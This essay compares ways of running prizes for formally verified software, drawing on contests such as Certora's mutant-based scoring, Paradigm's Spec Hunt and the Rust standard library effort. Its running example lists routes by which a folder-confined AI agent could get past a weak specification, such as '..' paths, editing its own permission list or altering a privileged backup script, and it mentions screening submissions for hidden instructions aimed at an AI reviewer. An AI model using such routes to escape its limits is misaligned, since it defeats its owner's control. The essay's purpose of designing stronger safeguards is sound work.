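ARIA chooses the teams it funds, so it can look closely at each specification. A prize is open to anyone, and its organisers have to announce in advance how they will recognise a winner. A checker can verify every proof, but somebody has to take responsibility for the specification. The organisers can write it themselves, leave it to the entrants and a jury, let the public look for flaws in it before the contest starts, or have a jury read only the entries that a checker has accepted.

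Suppose the owner of a computer wants an AI agent to edit the files in one folder and leave everything else alone. A first attempt at a specification might be:

```
whenever the agent writes to a path, that path begins with /project/
```

This specification has several gaps. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so /project/../payroll.txt begins with /project/ but refers to a file outside it. The specification restricts writing but not deleting, so the agent could delete files outside the folder. It could also start a second program that writes anywhere. And an agent that never writes anything meets the specification and has the easiest proof.

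For a target like this, it's probably best to have people look for flaws in the specification first, then have a checker score the proofs and a jury review the finalists' assumptions. If the target is already a mathematical statement, the prize hardly needs a jury.

### The organisers write the specification and a checker scores the proofs

The contest better.codes, which opened in August 2026, is almost purely mechanical. It concerns SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a calculation correctly. Engineers want 128 bits of security (each extra bit roughly halves a cheat's chance of success), but for most systems in use, that figure depends on unproved conjectures. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), entrants use their own AI agents to prove a higher figure for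 one fixed problem. A comparator program confirms that the entrant's theorem exactly matches the organisers' statement, and Lean checks the proof. Successful proofs go into a public repository, where other entrants can build on them.

The leaderboard lean-eval, on Lean's website, also uses a comparator. Anyone can propose a hard mathematical problem, and the maintainers review it carefully before adding it. To limit how much a reviewer has to read, they want problems that mostly use existing definitions from Lean's mathematical library, plus perhaps a page of extra set-up. A solution only has to be correct, and readable or reusable code gets no extra credit. If 20 problems receive 50 solutions each, people review 20 statements and a machine checks 1,000 solutions.

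One specification can sometimes serve a whole class of tasks. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem defined a correct translation once and had a machine apply the definition to every statement. A prize for speeding up existing programs could work the same way, with the old program as the specification, although any faults in the old program would carry over to the new one.

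A prize with no jury has many advantages. It can accept any number of entries, and entrants can find out within minutes whether a proof works. An unknown student gets the same treatment as a famous laboratory, and nobody wins by giving a good interview. Judges' preferences for particular tools can't affect the result, which matters because VerifyThis judges admit they may be biased. Entrants can also read the exact winning condition before they spend months on the problem, whereas with a jury they may only learn afterwards what counted.

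However, the sponsor has to pay for whatever the specification allows. If the first entry to pass the checker is the file-writing agent that never writes, it wins. Other entrants couldn't appeal on the grounds that it is useless, because the checker worked correctly. They could appeal only against a malfunction, such as the comparator rejecting a theorem that does match, and rerunning the comparator could settle that.

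The organisers could reserve the right to correct the specification. Ramanujan Machine's *The Ramanujan Challenge* (2026) reserved this right for a July 2026 contest on formulas for mathematical constants. If someone found an ambiguity or a typographical error, its organisers could correct the statement and judge every submission against the new version. This is reasonable for a misprinted formula, because anyone can calculate both sides to many digits and see that they differ. It would be harder to justify in the file-writing contest. If the organisers added "the agent must be able to save changes to permitted files" after six months, they would protect the sponsor at the expense of entrants who had proved what the original rules required.

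### Entrants write the specification and a jury judges it

If entrants write the specification, as in much of VerifyThis, they bear more of the risk, because an entrant can lose if the jury notices a gap in it. If the jury misses the gap, the sponsor still pays for an unsafe agent.

For example, an entrant might keep a list of permitted files and prove that the agent writes only to files on the list. If the list is itself a file in the project folder, the agent can add payroll.txt to it and then write to payroll.txt. The proof is still valid and the claim sounds right in an interview, so a jury would have to ask where the list is kept to find the problem. An entrant who knows about the problem can steer the interview away from it.

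Juries are also slow. VerifyThis interviews take 20 to 30 minutes per team. At that pace, interviewing 1,000 entrants would take 333 to 500 hours, or 42 to 63 eight-hour days, not counting time to reread files. With two judges in each interview, that is 667 to 1,000 hours of expert time. Several panels could work at once, but each would apply its own standard.

Rereading 1,000 entries at 15 minutes each, the pace of CLEVER's reviewers, would add 250 hours, and those reviewers still missed many faults.

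An entrant may also have little recourse against a jury's decision. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, for a contest in which people submitted questions, state that "All decisions of judges are final." Such a rule settles disputes quickly, but it also means that a mistaken decision about a specification stands.

Waiting can make a jury's task easier. Riehl (2026), in *Milestone Prize in Formal Verification*, reports that the American Mathematical Society has re-established a $5,000 prize for influential work in a journal or a code repository. By the time work is influential, other people have used its definitions and had a chance to notice faults. Judges at a short event don't have this advantage. One such event, Emergence AI's *LeanLang for Verified Autonomy* (2026), was a two-day hackathon on provably reliable systems of AI agents, which makes it one of the closest existing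 contests to the file-writing example.

### Hidden bugs as part of the jury

Certora, which makes verification tools for smart contracts, uses a partly mechanical method to judge specifications that entrants write. It gives entrants a finished program and asks them to write formal rules about it. It also prepares mutants of the program (copies with bugs added) and keeps most of them secret. A rule earns money if it is true of the original program but false of a mutant.

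The 2025 contest on the lending system Blend offered up to $20,000 for formal verification (Code4rena, *Blend V2 Audit + Certora Formal Verification*, 2025). Certora (2025) allotted 70% of the money to properties that caught secret mutants, 20% to properties that exposed real bugs and 10% to properties that caught published mutants. If n people catch the same mutant, each gets 0.9ⁿ⁻¹/n points. Someone who catches it alone gets 1 point, two people get 0.45 each, and ten people get about 0.04 each. This rewards entrants for thinking of properties that others have missed.

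Certora (2025), in *Inside Certora's First Soroban Contests*, reports the results of this contest and another one that year:

| Contest | Participants | Rules written | Rules that caught a mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 21 | 996 | 229 (23%) |
| Aquarius | 26 | 1,627 | 456 (28%) |

A jury spending five minutes on each rule would need 219 hours to read all 2,623, but only 57 hours to read the 685 that caught something. One of these requires that a pool end up unchanged after a user deposits money and then withdraws the same amount. It is short, a non-specialist can understand it, and it caught three mutants.

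The other 1,938 rules may still be useful, because they could cover bugs that nobody put into a mutant. A rule can also miss a mutant without being weak, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program, as Certora's *Gambit* points out.

Certora allows narrow appeals. It publishes the mutants with the preliminary results, and entrants have 72 hours to show that a rule caught a mutant after all. They must provide one run where the rule holds for the original program and another where it fails for the mutant, so both sides can check the claim.

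Entrants can also exploit the scoring. A rule that copies the program's code will catch almost any mutant, but it can't catch any mistakes in the original. Certora therefore reserves the right to remove mutants caught only by low-quality rules, such as copies of the code. An earlier contest, described in Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023), didn't count a rule unless the entrant had explained it in simple English. People still have to make some judgements about quality, but fewer than they would without mutants.

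For the file-writing agent, the organisers could prepare mutants that delete files outside the folder or edit the list of permitted files. A specification that accepted either would lose points. The contest would still miss misbehaviour that the organisers hadn't thought of.

### People attack the specification before the organisers freeze it

The investment firm Paradigm runs a contest, Spec Hunt, to find errors in a specification. Solidity, a language for smart contracts, has no official formal definition apart from its compiler, so Paradigm wrote one in Lean. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* says the firm expects this definition to still contain many undetected errors. Contestants look for programs that behave differently under the Lean definition and the real compiler.

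According to Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, software first rejects programs that use excluded features and screens the file for hidden instructions to the AI agent that will review it. The agent then runs the program both ways and compares the results. If they differ, it corrects the Lean definition, and the submitter gets a point but no money. The next person to submit the same fault in a different program gets nothing, because the correction has removed the difference. Any contest that uses an AI judge would probably need a similar screen for hidden instructions.

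Spec Hunt can be largely automatic because the compiler shows what the right answer is. Nothing plays that role for the file-writing agent, but people could still attack its specification in a similar way:

1. The organisers publish a plain-language description of what they want and a draft specification.
2. For two months, anyone can submit a program that provably meets the draft but does something unwanted, or a good program that the draft rejects.
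3. A jury decides whether each complaint is justified, and the organisers revise the draft.
4. The organisers freeze the specification, and a checker scores the entries.

In this design, the jury has an easier job because it considers one example at a time. Most people could decide whether the agent may delete payroll.txt, even if they couldn't tell whether a page of logic forbids it. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can challenge it before the freeze, when a change does little harm to the other entrants. After the freeze, the contest has most of the advantages of a mechanical prize.

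The main weakness is that someone who finds a gap may keep quiet about it and use it to win. Suppose the folder contains a backup script that the computer runs every night with full permissions. Because the script is in the folder, the agent can edit it, and the script can then change any file on the computer. An entrant who notices this could report it for a $1,000 reward or save it for the second round, where the prize is $100,000. If the entrant thinks there is a 30% chance that the gap will survive and lead to a win, keeping quiet is worth $30,000 on average.

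A higher reward would help, and so would more people looking. If 49 other people each have an independent 5% chance of finding the gap, the chance that they all miss it is about 8%. But they will tend to look in the same places, so the true chance of a miss would be higher. High rewards also tempt the people who draft the specification to leave gaps for their friends to find. The organisers would need to bar them and their families, as the Blend contest barred employees of Blend and Certora and their relatives.

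### A checker filters the entries and a jury reads the rest

The contest to verify Rust's standard library works roughly this way. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, except in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", and the library contains a lot of it. The organisers divide the work into challenges, each with a list of functions, success criteria and a reward. Contributors write preconditions and postconditions for the functions and prove them with an approved tool.

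Under the rules in *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, reviewers look only at solutions that pass the automatic checks, and at least two committee members must approve each one. They must assess whether the solution includes the safety conditions in the library's documentation, and whether it makes the proof easier by excluding inputs that can occur.

Le Blanc and Lam (2025) report in *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)* that the contest offers rewards of $5,000 to $25,000 and that 9 of its 27 challenges had accepted solutions by October 2025. They say it focuses on safety partly because Rust has a well-understood list of forbidden behaviours, while people disagree about how much a proof of full correctness should cover. The organisers therefore had much of the specification before they started.

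The reviewers were still necessary. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues describe an automatic tool that verified 11,970 functions, only 295 of them against a written contract. Most of the others were ordinary safe functions, for which the result is useful even without a contract. But 622 were unsafe functions with no stated precondition. Either they are harmless in the respects the tool checks, or the danger lies in something it doesn't check. Cook and colleagues say that deciding which is true of a given function requires human review or another kind of analysis. A contest that paid for each verified function would pay the same in both cases.

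The contest has also given people a reason to read the library's documentation closely. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports that the contest has found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities but has exposed incorrect safety comments and missing "unsafe" labels. A bounty that paid only for vulnerabilities would not have rewarded these findings.

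Human reviewers may not be neutral, however. Le Blanc and Lam say the committee is mostly Amazon staff, and Amazon develops Kani, the tool behind six of the nine solutions. Nothing suggests the committee favoured Kani, which was also the first tool to get approval. But a contest with reviewers from several competing groups would be easier to defend.

An entrant might prove that the file-writing agent stays in the folder, but assume that no path contains ".." and that no other program moves folders while the agent is running. The checker would accept the proof. The jury would then ask what makes those assumptions true on a real computer. The entrant risks having months of work rejected at this last stage. If the jury accepts a bad assumption, the sponsor and the agent's users bear the risk instead.

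This design saves the most time when few entries pass the checker. If it leaves 24 finalists out of 1,000, the interviews take 8 to 12 hours instead of 333 to 500. But AI systems are making valid proofs much easier to produce, and a future contest could have 900 entries that pass. The organisers would then need another way to make a shortlist, such as counting how many ordinary editing tasks each agent can complete.

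Several other contests combine machine scores with human judgement. AIxCC's *Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025), for a US government contest in finding and fixing software bugs, lists automated verification, then analysis and audits after the round. AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* require a successfully graded submission before the sponsor reads a write-up and judges it at its discretion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets aside $275,000 of its $700,000 for the best write-up.

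The Ramanujan Challenge decides what to read first by the type of evidence. Its organisers wanted to avoid an "overwhelming verification process", so they ranked the evidence they would accept:

1. A formal proof in a system such as Lean, with comments that explain the definitions and the main steps.
2. A derivation in established computer algebra software that exposes each symbolic step.
3. A proof written for human readers, which the organisers evaluate "when possible".

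The submission log has more than 150 entries, including some repeats. At 20 to 30 minutes each, 150 would take 50 to 75 hours. The organisers also refuse to treat software written during the contest as a trusted authority. A provable-safety prize should probably copy this rule, because an entrant who supplies both the proof and the checker could write a checker that accepts anything.

A ranking also makes clear what weaker evidence is worth. The Rust organisers accepted randomised tests as a solution to one challenge, which had a listed reward of $20,000. The tests found two bugs, but Cook and colleagues warn that the tests aren't a formal proof. A safety prize that pays for such tests should state this in its rules and set a lower reward for them.

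### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who bears the risk of a wrong specification | What an entrant can appeal | How the file-writing agent could win unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers write, checker scores | The sponsor and later users | A fault in the checker | It never writes to a file |
| Entrants write, jury judges | The entrant if the jury sees the gap, otherwise the sponsor and users | Very little, if the jury's decision is final | It edits its own list of permitted files |
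| Public attack, then freeze | The sponsor and users, for gaps that nobody reports | Rulings made before the freeze | Its maker keeps quiet about the backup script |
| Checker filters, jury reads | The finalist if the jury rejects an assumption, otherwise the sponsor and users | The filter's result, and the jury's if it gives reasons | Its proof assumes away ".." and the jury doesn't object |

The sponsor and users appear in every row because no design guarantees that somebody will notice a gap. The designs differ more in how many chances people get to notice it, and in whether those chances come before the prize is paid.

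### Safeguards

The organisers could continue to offer the reward for programs that meet the specification but defeat its purpose after they freeze the text. They could hold back part of the prize for a year and use it to pay anyone who shows that the winning agent can damage files outside the folder. This would also make it riskier to win with a secret gap. But honest winners would have to wait for their money, and the rules would need to define damage clearly enough to prevent a second dispute about the specification.

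Hidden properties make it harder for entrants to build an agent around the published tests. For instance, the organisers could secretly check whether each agent leaves the backup script alone. Each hidden property should follow from the published description of what the owner wants, so that no entrant loses for breaking a rule that nobody could have guessed. The organisers should also publish the hidden properties afterwards and allow corrections, as Certora does with its mutants. The next contest then needs new ones.

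Another option is to have two groups write specifications separately and require the agent to meet both. If one group forgets about deletion, the other may remember it. Where the specifications conflict, as two of those for HAGRID did, the organisers learn that the description was ambiguous or that one group misread it. However, because both groups read the same description, they may both overlook the backup script. The extra specification also costs money and gives entrants more to prove.

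Publishing the jury's reasons is the easiest addition to any design with a jury. After the 2022 VerifyThis competition, outsiders couldn't tell why the team with the most marks came joint second. In the file-writing contest, the jury could publish a short list of the unwanted behaviours it had considered, with the line of the specification that rules out each one. If the list omitted the backup script, a rival or a future user could point that out. To write the list, the jury would also have to look for the line that forbids deletion, and might find that the specification doesn't have one.
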